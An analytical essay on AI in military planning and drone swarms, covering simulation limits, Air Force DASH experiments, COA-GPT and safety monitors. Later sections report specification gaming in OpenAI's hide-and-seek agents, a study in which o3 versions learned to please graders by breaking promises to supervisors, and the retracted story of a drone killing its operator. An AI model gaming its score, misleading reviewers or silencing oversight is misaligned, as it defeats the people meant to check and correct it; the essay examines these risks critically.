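Accurate simulators exist for flight, though DARPA still found differences when AI moved to a real aircraft. Simulating an enemy is much harder. In self-play, the opponent is usually another version of the same program, so the program learns tactics that beat opponents like itself. Simpson points out that operations also differ from training because "the enemy has a vote".

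Libratus partly addresses the problem of deception. It looked for a strategy close to a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone, rather than guessing how an opponent would play. In two-player poker, such a strategy does not lose on average even to a perfect opponent, and the calculation already includes bluffing. Rowe and Skalnes argue that the method could help with military planning if someone could model the real world in a suitable form.

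That condition is hard to meet. Even in poker, Libratus had to work with a simplified game that treated bets of $100 and $101 as the same. When its opponents found situations it handled badly, its developers had it calculate better responses overnight. A military planner would also have to list the enemy's options, because a simulator can prepare a swarm for decoys such as inflatable rocket launchers only if someone has included them.

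Falco trained on billions of dogfights in software, where repetition is easy. In war, small drones attack vehicles so often that engineers can learn from the results, but an army may fight a particular campaign only once. Kim proposes using simulation to fill this gap. He cites the Louisiana Maneuvers, exercises in which about 400,000 American soldiers practised large battles before the United States entered the Second World War, and writes that AI could run such exercises millions of times.

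Running a simulation many times reduces the effect of luck but not of a wrong assumption. Suppose software compares an unusual plan that depends on radio links with a conventional plan that depends on them less. The simulator assumes that the enemy jams the radios in 10 per cent of battles, but the real enemy notices how much the attackers need them and jams them in 70 per cent. The simulation will overestimate the unusual plan's chances of success however many times it is run.

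| Plan | Success with working radios | Success when jammed | Success in the simulator | Success in the war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 80% | 20% | 74% | 38% |
| Conventional | 60% | 50% | 59% | 53% |

The unusual plan does clearly better in the simulator but clearly worse in the war. Running the simulation a million times would measure the 74 per cent more precisely but would not bring it closer to 38. Kim sensibly suggests varying the assumptions and looking for plans that work under many of them. Testing both levels of jamming would expose the problem here. But planners can vary only the assumptions they have noticed, and the Louisiana Maneuvers themselves encouraged the army to create tank-destroyer battalions that it disbanded after the Second World War for lack of use.

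The argument from games is therefore fairly strong for narrow tasks such as aiming a gun, timing a missile launch or dividing targets among drones. These tasks have a clear score, depend largely on physics and are easy to repeat. The argument is weak for planning a whole campaign, where a military tactic as unexpected as AlphaGo's move 37 would matter most.

### Mathematics and the missing proof checker

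AI has also surprised experts outside games, in mathematics. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946, The Decoder reported that month. Erdős thought that the number of pairs of points in a plane lying exactly one unit apart could grow only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that it can grow faster than that, and nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

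By July 2026, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions. This long-standing conjecture concerns when a set of algebraic formulas can be reversed. The mathematician Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the counterexample, but that it is extremely quick to verify. A checker only has to confirm that the formulas meet the conjecture's condition and that two different inputs give the same output, which means the formulas can't be reversed.

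These results strengthen the claim considerably. Specialists had worked on both problems for decades, and the models had no game or simulated battlefield to practise on. But mathematicians could check the answer instead of trusting the machine. An enemy who survives a clever attack can also prepare for the next one, whereas a conjecture stays the same after someone finds a counterexample.

War has no complete equivalent of a proof checker, but staff can check parts of a plan. Suppose software proposes sending forty drones through a mountain pass to attack rocket launchers from behind. Staff can use ordinary calculations to check whether the drones have enough battery power, whether the mountains hide them from a known radar and whether they will arrive together. The plan could pass every available check and still fail because the launchers are decoys or the enemy has put a new radar in the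 pass.

A field exercise can reveal more than a simulator, especially if the opposing side is free to respond. But friendly soldiers still play the enemy, using what they know of it, so the exercise would also miss a secret weapon or an unfamiliar way of thinking.

Hill and Blair suggest checking plans by comparing the recommendations of independently developed AI systems. A plan would reach the commander only if several systems recommended much the same thing, and if they disagreed, people would look more closely. Artillery crews already do something similar when they fire only if two separate calculations match. This could catch many errors. If three systems each made a particular mistake 10 per cent of the time, independently of one another, all three would make it together only once in a thousand cases. But if the mistake came from a false intelligence report that all three used, they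 would all make it together.

Checking whether systems agree also works best for ordinary answers. Two artillery calculations should match because both describe the path of the same shell. But only one system may find a brilliant plan, so a rule requiring agreement could reject it along with the bad ones. AlphaGo's move 37 would have been rejected if the Go experts watching had needed to agree with it.

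Combat is the most realistic test of the advice, but the commander has to decide whether to follow it beforehand. Even the result of combat is ambiguous because, as Simpson points out, nobody can observe what would have happened under a different plan. Hill and Blair's own historical example, Ulysses Grant's Vicksburg campaign of 1863, has the same limitation. Grant cut his army loose from its supply lines, against the judgement of his subordinate William Sherman, and captured the city. His success shows that the plan could work, but Sherman may still have been right about the odds.

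## AI-written plans in headquarters

Grant could overrule Sherman because the commander chooses the plan. In a modern headquarters, a staff prepares that choice by drafting courses of action, which are candidate plans for the same mission. In one, troops might cross a river at two bridges at once, while in another they might feint in the north and attack in the south. US Army staffs study the mission, the ground and the enemy, draft several plans, test each against an officer who plays the enemy, and recommend one. The commander accepts, changes or rejects it, and the staff turns the decision into orders.

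Gallitelli (2025) writes in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* that drafting plans takes hours or days, so a commander usually sees only two or three. Software can now sort the intelligence, match weapons to targets and draft the plans. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues note in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* that developers have begun to advertise systems that both analyse battlefield data and act on it.

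AI may next change the war games in which staffs test their draft plans. A senior US Air Force official said on 30 November 2026 that AI would transform war games in the coming years, according to *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026). This could help staffs test far more plans but, as with Kim's simulated battles, more runs would not expose a wrong assumption about the enemy.

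### COA-GPT

*COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) describes an early attempt by two US Army researchers to have a language model draft plans. They used versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 without training them for the task. The model's instructions included a few lines of military doctrine, the mission and the position of every unit on both sides.

The battle took place on a modified map of the video game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross a river by its bridges, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective in the far corner. The model gave each friendly unit a single order at the start, either to attack a particular enemy unit or to move to a point and fight whatever it met on the way.

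A person could then correct the plan in ordinary words. To keep the comparison fair, Goecks and Waytowich gave every plan the same two corrections. In the first, both aviation units were to attack the enemy's aviation unit. In the second, only the scout was to go to one of the bridges, and the remaining ground units were to split into two groups, one for each enemy artillery unit.

A plan earned 10 points for each unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge. The researchers compared COA-GPT with earlier reinforcement-learning systems and with a human expert who played the scenario 15 times with a mouse and keyboard. The best of the earlier systems had trained in 112,000 simulated battles. Each version of COA-GPT wrote five plans, and the researchers ran each plan ten times.

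Even without corrections, the text-only version of COA-GPT outscored all the earlier AI systems on average. A version that also received a picture of the battlefield roughly matched those earlier systems. Corrections raised the scores, and the best version finished 3.4 per cent behind the human expert. But COA-GPT lost more of its own units than the other systems did, while the human lost the fewest and destroyed the most enemy units.

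Goecks and Waytowich suggest that COA-GPT's losses were high because its units followed one order for the whole battle, whereas its rivals could give new orders throughout. That is plausible, and it makes the small gap in score more impressive. But the enemy was easy to plan against. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the crossings, its aviation flew a set patrol, and the model was given all their exact starting positions. The second correction was also almost a plan in itself, so the person who wrote it deserves some credit for the final score. Because the game has little randomness, 50 runs of five plans are not much more informative than five runs.

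The models are now several generations old, so their scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. The division of labour, in which software drafts the plan and a person corrects it, is less dated.

### The Air Force's DASH experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force began a series of two-week experiments called DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), in which software developers and military crews worked on the same planning problems. Public statements about the results seem to conflict. In September 2025, Major General Robert Claude of the Space Force said that the machines' plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". In January 2026, the Air Force announced that 97 per cent of one system's plans were viable, compared with 48 per cent of those written by people.

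The two statements are about different experiments. General Claude was discussing DASH 2, held in the summer of 2025, in which software chose weapons for targets. He said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that the software took about eight seconds to produce ten options, while people took 16 minutes to produce three. But it could recommend a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud, which can hide the target from the sensor. He blamed this partly on the short time the developers had to build in checks.

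*Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* (Henley), the official account, is more enthusiastic but broadly compatible. It describes the software's accuracy as "on par" with that of people. In one case, 70 per cent of the recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that to more than 90 per cent. It also reports that the software produced 30 times as many options as human teams, whereas General Claude's figures give a ratio of about three. The two ratios probably measure different things, such as options per hour and options per problem.

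The 97 per cent comes from DASH 3, held in September 2025, which gave crews and software the broader task of writing whole courses of action, such as a plan to protect a disabled, drifting Navy ship. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* quotes the experiment's director, Colonel John Ohlund, as saying that software produced such plans in under a minute and that the best system reached 97 per cent. People took about 19 minutes. Ohlund's statement that his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, also refers to DASH 3. One participant called some of the output "about 80% solutions", meaning that each plan was a good start that needed more work, not that 80 per cent of the plans were viable.

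| Experiment | Task | Time, software and people | Share judged workable, software | Share judged workable, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | 8 seconds and 16 minutes | 70% in one case; "on par" with people overall | No figure |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Write a course of action | Under 1 minute and 19 minutes | 97% for the best system | 48% |
| MASH, May 2026 | Three planning tasks in sequence | One crew did five or six tasks with software in the time of one | No figure | No figure |
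| DASH, July 2026 | Problems with no perfect answer | No figure | No figure | No figure |

The later result may reflect better software, but DASH 3 may not have tested for the mistake General Claude described. Its simulation could not fully include weather, so organisers announced effects such as closed airfields themselves.

Ohlund gave several reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The company with the best system had reformatted the briefing data and rewritten the text so its software could use them. The people had an hour to solve problems outside their normal training, and the organisers deliberately put them under stress. One participant had two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. None of the systems was ready for operational use.

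Some of the software's advantage is still real, because people and software received the same 20 or so pages of briefing, and the people forgot or misremembered parts of it under pressure, as they would in a war. But comparing the best of several systems with people in general is misleading. It would be fairer to compare the best system with the best crew, or the average system with the average crew, and neither Henley nor Breaking Defense gives the figures needed to do that.

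The Air Force also asked whether plans were "tactically valid", which presumably means that they followed tactics experts consider sound. A plan as strange as AlphaGo's move 37 might well have failed that test. The 97 per cent figure is therefore good evidence that software can write competent plans quickly, but hardly any evidence that it can write brilliant plans that humans would not foresee.

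### The 2026 experiments

In May 2026 the Air Force linked several companies' software together in an experiment called MASH. One program recommended what to do about a target, another ranked the weapons or other means of doing it, and a third added whatever support the attack needed (Henley, 2026, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Captain Adam Sochia said that a week earlier his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task, but could do five or six with the software. Some of that gain may have come from a week's practice, and developers sat behind the crews and changed the software while the crews worked.

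Ohlund said in DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* that analysis was continuing and that early trends resembled previous successes. He mentioned faster decisions and more viable options but gave no percentage for accuracy. Accuracy matters more when programs work in sequence, because each can pass its mistakes to the next. If three programs are each right 97 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right about 91 per cent of the time. The Air Force divides planning into 13 steps, of which DASH 3 tested one. On the same assumptions, about 67 per cent of plans would get through all 13 steps without an error. People could catch some of those errors, but checking every step would use up much of the time saved.

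Another DASH experiment followed in July. According to Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the crew had to deal with changes during the scenario to the rules of engagement, which set out when they may use force. Ohlund said the Air Force was moving towards ambiguous problems and game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others choose. Such problems are closer to war but harder to score. If a problem has no perfect answer, experts may disagree about which plans are workable, and a single percentage would hide that disagreement.

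### The commander's dilemma

When software recommends an ordinary plan, the staff can judge it in the usual way. Simpson is interested in plans that break accepted rules. Suppose the software recommends sending a tank into a town where a commander would normally send infantry on foot. Tanks are vulnerable in towns because soldiers can hide in buildings and attack them at close range.

The software may have a good reason for sending the tank into the town. Perhaps its intelligence shows that there are almost certainly no enemy infantry nearby, and the tank is fast and powerful enough to drive the enemy out of positions they are still preparing on the far side, where they could block a vital bridge. Or the software may have missed soldiers in the houses who will kill the crew. The commander cannot tell these cases apart unless she can see how the software weighed the possibilities.

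If she refuses, any board of inquiry would understand why she kept a tank out of a town, but she may be rejecting the software's most valuable advice. If she accepts, she risks the mission and the crew. Simpson adds that a surprising plan usually makes some soldiers safer by exposing others to more danger, and those others may not know it.

Simpson accepts that training with the software would help the commander by showing her how often it was right, but he does not accept that this would remove the dilemma. A track record covers the system as a whole rather than the particular plan she has been given, and it becomes less reliable as the enemy adapts. He concludes that much of the responsibility would move from the commander to those who approved the software.

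Simpson makes the dilemma as hard as possible by assuming that inspecting the plan cannot settle it, but inspection could often settle part of it. The tank plan depends mainly on whether enemy infantry are in the town. A small drone could look for them, though the search would take time and soldiers in cellars are hard to find. Simpson's assumption is more realistic for a plan that depends on hundreds of weak clues. A language model can also explain its plan, as COA-GPT did, but the explanation may not match what led the model to recommend it.

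### How much review helps

Suppose that one in ten of a system's surprising plans is excellent and the rest are mistakes, and that reviewers judge both kinds correctly 70 per cent of the time. Out of 100 plans, they approve seven of the ten excellent ones and 30 per cent of the 90 mistakes, which is 27. Seven of the 34 approved plans, or about 21 per cent, are therefore excellent.

Approval has doubled the chance that a plan is excellent, but an approved plan is still probably a mistake. The table shows how much a better reviewer or a better planner would help.

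| Excellent plans per 100 | Reviewers correct | Plans approved | Excellent share of approved plans | Excellent plans rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 34 | 21% | 3 |
| 10 | 90% | 18 | 50% | 1 |
| 30 | 70% | 42 | 50% | 9 |
| 30 | 90% | 34 | 79% | 3 |

Raising the reviewers' accuracy to 90 per cent improves the quality of approved plans as much as tripling the number of excellent plans the planner writes. The better planner still produces more value, because reviewers approve 21 excellent plans instead of nine, although they also reject nine excellent ones.

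Adding a second reviewer has the same drawbacks as Hill and Blair's rule that several AI systems must agree. Even if the two reviewers' errors are independent, requiring both to approve raises the share of approved plans that are excellent only from 21 to 38 per cent, and loses about half of the excellent plans.

The assumed accuracy of 70 per cent may be too high, because these plans by definition look wrong to experts. If reviewers were right only half the time, their approval would add no information, and an approved plan would still have a 10 per cent chance of being excellent. At 40 per cent accuracy, the chance would fall to about 7 per cent, and the commander would do better to pick a surprising plan at random. Go experts first thought move 37 was a mistake, which suggests that reviewers could judge this badly, though one move doesn't establish how often that happens.

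A surprising plan with a 21 per cent chance of being excellent can still be worth approving, but the average gain from an excellent plan has to be about four times the average loss from a mistake, because there are 27 mistakes for every seven excellent plans. Suppose each excellent plan would save 100 soldiers compared with the staff's own plan, and each mistake would lose 20. Approving all 34 plans would save 700 soldiers and lose 540. If each mistake lost 40 soldiers instead, the losses would rise to 1,080. Some surprising plans would be ordinary rather than harmful, which would make approval more attractive.

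AI can also produce more plans than staff have time to review. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions in an hour. At one minute per solution, reviewing one program's output would take more than 100 hours, so in practice software would have to rank the solutions and choose which few the staff saw. That software could discard an excellent plan before anyone saw it.

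### The critics and the advocates

Gallitelli, an Italian Army major, thinks planning software encourages armies to trust numbers too much. He draws on Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, who argued that numerical comparisons leave out courage and will, that the enemy reacts, and that much of the information in war is wrong. His main cautionary example from history is Vietnam, where the Pentagon under Defense Secretary Robert McNamara measured progress by counting enemy dead. Units exaggerated the counts, and even accurate ones would have been a poor measure of the enemy's determination.

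Gallitelli sees a similar danger in COA-GPT's score, which gives points for destroying enemy units but doesn't account for civilians or the enemy's will to fight. A unit that crosses a bridge, destroys an enemy unit and is then destroyed scores the same as one that crosses safely without a fight, though a commander would rarely consider those results equal.

His warning about overfitting, in which a system learns its training examples too closely and fails on new ones, is less convincing here. It applies better to the reinforcement-learning systems that COA-GPT beat, since they had practised the same scenario many thousands of times. He also supports his doubts about language models with a badly outdated test in which ChatGPT 3.5 got only two of ten references right.

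Gallitelli still wants armies to use AI, partly because it can produce dozens of plans in the time a staff needs for two or three. He proposes a successor to COA-GPT that would attach a confidence estimate to each plan and revise the plan as the battle changed. A person would take over when the software's uncertainty passed a set limit. He would test the system in exercises where both sides had AI.

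In *Beyond Linear Planning*, Liikola and Blomvall (2025) think human staffs are the ones who oversimplify war, because they break a problem into neat parts and try to predict the enemy's actions far in advance. They propose a bigger change, in which staffs would plan with many AI agents (programs that pursue tasks with some independence). One agent might predict the enemy's next move while another criticises the plan, and people and agents would keep revising the plan together during the fighting.

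They hope such teams will find "noninstitutionalized novel alternatives", or options that an army's habits would rule out. The best result would be a "paradigmatic surprise", an action that the enemy cannot understand with its existing ideas about war. Their clearest example is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Soldiers without insignia took over the regional parliament on 27 February, and Russia denied any involvement. More than two weeks later, Western media were still calling the soldiers "armed gunmen" and "separatists".

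Crimea is good evidence that such a surprise can be valuable, but people devised it without AI agents, so it doesn't show that agents would find similar plans. Liikola and Blomvall suggest that agents might have helped the defenders recognise what was happening, but concede that they might not have prevented it. Even recognition is uncertain, because a system sensitive enough to detect such an operation might also raise many false alarms. Better evidence comes from a study they cite, in which teams that included AI had better shared awareness of the situation than all-human teams, but the study simulated emergency responses, which are different from inventing a new way to fight.

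The two articles appeared in the same issue of the *Journal of Advanced Military Studies*, so neither is a reply to the other, but each contains an answer to the other's main argument. Gallitelli shares Johnson's objection that past data cannot show when an enemy will do something new. Adding more agents would not solve this if they all learned from similar records. Liikola and Blomvall could reply that human planners also learn from the past, and that uncertainty is a reason to revise plans continuously. They share Gallitelli's fear of false precision, and warn that using AI mainly to simplify information would bring back the mechanical planning they want to escape.

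They disagree most sharply over how much authority to give the software. Gallitelli wants it to remain an adviser whose output officers constantly question. Liikola and Blomvall describe agents that act as advisers "and even leaders", and that could carry out plans as well as write them. They acknowledge that too much independence could make it unclear who is accountable and weaken human judgement, and that leading people requires empathy. Gallitelli has the stronger case on authority, because nobody has shown that agents can be trusted with such decisions in a real campaign. But Liikola and Blomvall are probably right that checking a finished plan once works poorly against an enemy who keeps changing.

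Neither approach fully solves the commander's problem. A confidence estimate is useful when the software has identified the gaps in its information, but if it has wrongly ruled out infantry in the town, the estimate may be too high. Continuous revision would let the commander commit in stages. She could send the tank as far as the first houses while drones searched the streets, and call it back if they found soldiers. Committing in stages would help least with a plan like Grant's, which depended on committing the army before the enemy could respond.

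## When an unexpected solution is a harmful one

The same training process can produce both brilliant plans and mistakes, which is partly why a commander has trouble telling them apart. Reinforcement learning kept AlphaGo's strange moves because they won games. It would also keep a simulated swarm's manoeuvre that endangered soldiers on its own side, if the manoeuvre destroyed more targets and the score did not count the danger to them.

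Harmful surprises have three main causes:

- The objective leaves out something that people care about.
- The simulator differs from the real world, so a method that works in training fails or does damage outside it.
- Several machines interact badly, although each one works as designed.

These causes need different remedies. Improving the objective won't correct the simulator, and testing each drone alone won't reveal a fault in how the drones interact.

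### Hide-and-seek

Specification gaming means scoring well on the stated objective in a way its designers did not want. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes a well-known example from OpenAI, in which simulated agents were trained to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers moved around an area with walls, as well as boxes and ramps that they could drag and lock in place. At each step, the hiders gained a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise, while the seekers' score was the reverse. The seekers could not move for the first 40 per cent of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The score did not reward using the boxes or ramps.

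The teams learned by playing each other, and each new strategy put pressure on the other side to find a reply.

| Games played | New strategy |
|---|---|
| At first | Seekers chase and hiders run away |
| About 25 million | Hiders build shelters from boxes and lock them in place |
| About 100 million | Seekers use ramps to get over the walls of the shelters |
| About 110 million | Hiders drag the ramps to the edge of the area and lock them there |
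| About 380 million | Seekers climb a locked ramp onto a box and "surf" it to the shelter |
| Later | Hiders lock all the boxes before they build a shelter |

Box surfing surprised the researchers, who had expected locking the ramps to be the last stage. It worked because the simulator let an agent push itself along even when it was off the ground, and a box in its grip moved with it. A person standing on a real box cannot drag it this way. The same training and score that produced box surfing had also produced the shelters, which would work with real boxes.

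Box surfing exploited a fault in the simulator, while some hiders exploited a gap in the objective by running away from the play area behind boxes they carried as shields. This kept them out of sight but was not the game the researchers intended. The researchers used a ten-point penalty to discourage agents from straying too far. *Emergent tool use*, OpenAI's shorter account of the work, reports that agents quite often find unintended ways to exploit their surroundings or the simulated physics.

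Box surfing illustrates two problems with testing a drone controller. It appeared only after hundreds of millions of games, so a test at 200 million would have missed it. The scores were also a poor measure of what the agents had learned. The hiders' score kept falling even after they had learned how to counter box surfing, probably because small teams had too little time to lock every box. The researchers needed to examine the agents' movements and use of objects as well as the scores.

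### A score that counts only targets

Suppose engineers give a simulated swarm 10 points for every enemy vehicle it destroys and deduct nothing for endangering friendly troops. The easiest vehicles to hit may be the ones fighting those troops, because they are in the open and their crews are looking away from the swarm. Training would then favour attacks close to friendly troops. The table gives invented results for two methods.

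| Method | Vehicles destroyed | Friendly soldiers hit | Score with no penalty | Score with 3 points off per soldier | Score with 10 points off per soldier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vehicles close to friendly troops | 9 | 4 | 90 | 78 | 50 |
| Attack vehicles further back | 7 | 0 | 70 | 70 | 70 |

The penalty has to exceed five points per soldier before the safer method scores higher. Setting it means deciding, in effect, how many vehicles a soldier is worth, and few officers would want to leave that decision to a software engineer. A firm limit, such as no attacks within 300 metres of friendly troops, avoids weighing soldiers against vehicles, but the drones then need the troops' locations.

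A fault in the simulator can make a good objective ineffective. If the simulator contains no friendly troops, for example, the swarm learns nothing from the penalty for hitting them, however large, because it never incurs that penalty.

### The drone that did not kill its operator

In 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a simulated drone that earned points for destroying missile sites. In his story, the drone killed its operator because the operator kept forbidding attacks.

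No such simulation took place. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone 'attacked' operators* quotes a correction that the conference's host, the Royal Aeronautical Society, published on 2 June. Hamilton admitted that he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a "thought experiment" from outside the military. He also said that the Air Force had not tested any armed AI in this way, "real or simulated", according to TWZ's *Artificial intelligence enabled drone went full terminator in Air Force test*.

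Hamilton maintained that the outcome was plausible, though that depends on the design. Training could produce such an attack only if the simulator let the drone hit its operator and carry on afterwards. A drone that needs a person's approval for each attack gains nothing by killing that person, but one that can attack unless someone objects can score more by silencing the person who objects. This is an argument for having a human in the loop, who must approve each attack, rather than on the loop, who can only veto it.

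A less dramatic failure seems more likely. Suppose an operator approves attacks based on pictures the drones send, and the drones earn points for approved attacks. Training would favour whatever pictures win approval, including ones taken from an angle that hides a red cross on a truck's roof, even if the drones had no concept of deception.

### Models that learn to please their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows that training can push language models towards satisfying whoever or whatever scores their work. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one reinforcement-learning run. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents about the grader, the automated process that scores a model's answers. One set of documents described a grader that rewarded finishing the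 task by any means, and the other described a grader that rewarded honesty.

Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a task. With an earlier version from the training run, the copy trained to expect rewards for finishing broke the promise 40 per cent of the time, compared with 24 per cent for the other copy. With a version from late in the run, the rates were 87 and 9 per cent.

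Ordinary tests would probably not reveal whether a model follows the grader or the developers. Both kinds of model behave the same way, and can score highly, when the grader rewards what the developers want.

The versions tested had no safety training, so the result doesn't show how the released o3 would behave. The trend was also stronger on some tasks than others. But when Højmark and colleagues set users' preferences against developers', with no grader involved, the models' behaviour changed comparatively little over the run. This suggests that training had made the models more sensitive to graders in particular, rather than more responsive to the documents in general. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also disclosed cases of their agents acting outside instructions.

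These findings apply only partly to drones. A small drone's controller is usually a neural network that turns sensor readings into movements. It is not trained on text, so researchers could not use invented documents to change its beliefs about a grader, and it probably has no such beliefs. Hide-and-seek is a better guide to what can go wrong with it. In both kinds of system, training strengthens whatever scores well, whether or not the designers wanted it.

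The findings apply more directly to language models that draft plans for headquarters or translate a commander's orders for a swarm. A model that had learned to please graders might write plans that looked sound to staff officers but left out awkward facts. Nobody has shown this in a military system, but the officers' approval of a plan would be weak evidence that nothing had been left out.

### Failures that arise between machines

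Some failures come from how robots interact, even when the score and the simulator are both sound. *A Hazard-Informed Data Pipeline for Robotics Physical Safety* (2026) calls this "emergent harm" and gives the example of warehouse robots that each behave correctly but bring one another to a standstill.

A swarm could create a greater risk than anyone approved, even if every drone obeyed its own limit. Suppose each drone may attack a truck near a house only if its bomb has at most a 2 per cent chance of hurting someone inside. Jamming cuts the drones off from one another, and ten of them attack the same truck. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one bomb hurts someone could reach about 18 per cent. Designers could divide the 2 per cent limit among the ten drones in advance, allowing each a risk of only 0.2 per cent. That would keep the total near 2 per cent without any radio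 contact, but it would also rule out many attacks that a single drone could reasonably have made.

In *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming*, Hälterlein (2025) traces such failures to interactions inside the swarm, interactions with its operator, and surroundings its designers did not anticipate. An opposing swarm can also provoke them. He argues that some uncertainty about what a swarm will do cannot be eliminated, and cites a 2016 study by the US Defense Science Board, which found it difficult to predict whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

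He is probably right about swarms that adapt freely in combat, but less so about narrower tasks, such as the earlier one in which 250 quadcopters only had to agree on how to move.

### What tests can rule out

Testing every situation is impossible even for a modest swarm. Suppose each of 20 drones can be in one of five states: searching, attacking, returning, damaged or out of contact. The swarm then has 5<sup>20</sup>, or about 95 trillion, possible combinations. A computer that checked a million of them every second would need three years, and adding a drone would raise that to 15.

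This count treats every drone as different, because it usually matters which one is attacking. One may be over a village and another over an empty field. If only the number of drones in each state mattered, there would be 10,626 combinations, which engineers could easily check. Both counts leave out the drones' positions, the weather and the enemy.

Engineers therefore test a sample, which can miss rare faults. If a fault appears in 1 per cent of missions, there is about a 5 per cent chance that it will not appear in 300 trials. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, 300 trials without a failure therefore only rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent. At that rate, a force that flew 1,000 missions a month could have ten failures. Lowering the limit to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a failure.

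Even these figures assume that the trials are independent and resemble real missions. Strictly speaking, the count of trials also restarts after a software update.

### Limits on area and time

Limits on area and time restrict where and when a swarm can do harm, though they don't improve its choices. A short time limit also restricts the area, even when a drone has lost satellite navigation, because a drone flying at 20 metres a second can travel 12 kilometres in ten minutes but only 2.4 in two. A small battery enforces the time limit even if the software fails. However, these limits mean that the drones cannot wait long for a target or search far from the launch site.

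An area limit is more precise but depends on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026) describes safety methods that tighten their limits to allow for the worst possible error. This reduces the usable area. If the permitted area is a square one kilometre across, a drone whose estimated position may be wrong by 100 metres has to stay 100 metres inside the edge, which leaves 64 per cent of the square. If the error can reach 250 metres, only 25 per cent is left.

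Neither limit protects a civilian who is inside the area while the swarm is active.

### Monitors that override the controller

A monitor is a separate program that checks each command from the learned controller and replaces the unsafe ones. It can be simple enough for engineers to check thoroughly even when the controller is a neural network whose workings nobody can follow. Many monitors use a control barrier function, which in its simplest form restricts how fast a drone may approach a boundary:

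Maximum approach speed = k × remaining distance

If k is 0.2 per second, the drone may approach at up to 20 metres a second when it is 100 metres away, but only up to 2 metres a second when it is 10 metres away. It slows down as it gets closer and never crosses, provided it can brake hard enough and its measured position is right.

*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a more elaborate monitor on the X-62A, the modified F-16 that also flies under AI control. In these flights, from September 2024, a human pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. The monitor repeatedly predicted whether a level 180-degree turn would still keep the jet within them, and it blended more of that turn into the pilot's commands as the margin shrank.

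The jet stayed within its altitude limits and on the right side of a virtual fence in all the tests that included them. It slightly exceeded its g-force limits because the real controls responded in a more complicated way than the monitor's simplified model. The monitor also reduced performance. It sometimes intervened well before the jet reached a limit, the jet bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against one, and the pilot lost some control near the limits. Singletary runs a company that sells safety technology for robots, but the paper reports these drawbacks openly. None of the 14 tests required the jet to avoid other aircraft, which is the most basic problem for a swarm.

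Preventing collisions becomes harder as a swarm grows, because a monitor has to consider every pair of drones. Twenty drones form 190 pairs, and forty form 780. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) found that a central monitor for 20 simulated robots took 16.9 milliseconds per check, a third of the time available. It also needed each robot's position and intended action, which a jammed swarm could not supply. Running the check less often is risky, because safety filters keep their guarantees only if they run fast enough (*LEARN*, 2025).

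A monitor can also hide how unsafe a controller is. Gadipudi and colleagues trained robots with a standard method while a monitor corrected their dangerous moves. When they removed the monitor, the robots collided in 98 per cent of episodes. The controller had never been exposed to the consequences of its own mistakes, like a learner driver whose instructor always brakes in time. An army that trains a swarm behind a monitor should find out what happens when the monitor fails.

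The researchers' solution was to train the robots to imitate the monitor's corrections, especially in near-collisions. After this training, robots that used only information about their surroundings had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes without a monitor. By the arithmetic above, the true collision rate could still be as high as about 0.17 per cent. A controller trained with three robots could run teams of twenty, but it avoided all collisions only in teams of up to eight. The mathematical guarantee on collision risk depends on the training examples covering the situations the robots will meet, and an enemy will try to create situations they do not cover.

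Monitors work best for things a drone can measure, such as distance and height. A monitor meant to protect civilian trucks would need its own way of recognising them, and it might make the same mistakes as the controller. Another approach is to look for abnormal movement, but *Discovering Antagonists in Networks of Systems* (2025) notes that fixed rules for normal movement may be hard to write when a swarm's behaviour is learned or emergent.

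### Formal verification

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a system keeps some property in every situation a model covers. Researchers cannot prove that a swarm will never attack the wrong target, partly because nobody can define "the wrong target" precisely enough. They instead prove narrower things, such as that two drones will not collide in the next few seconds.

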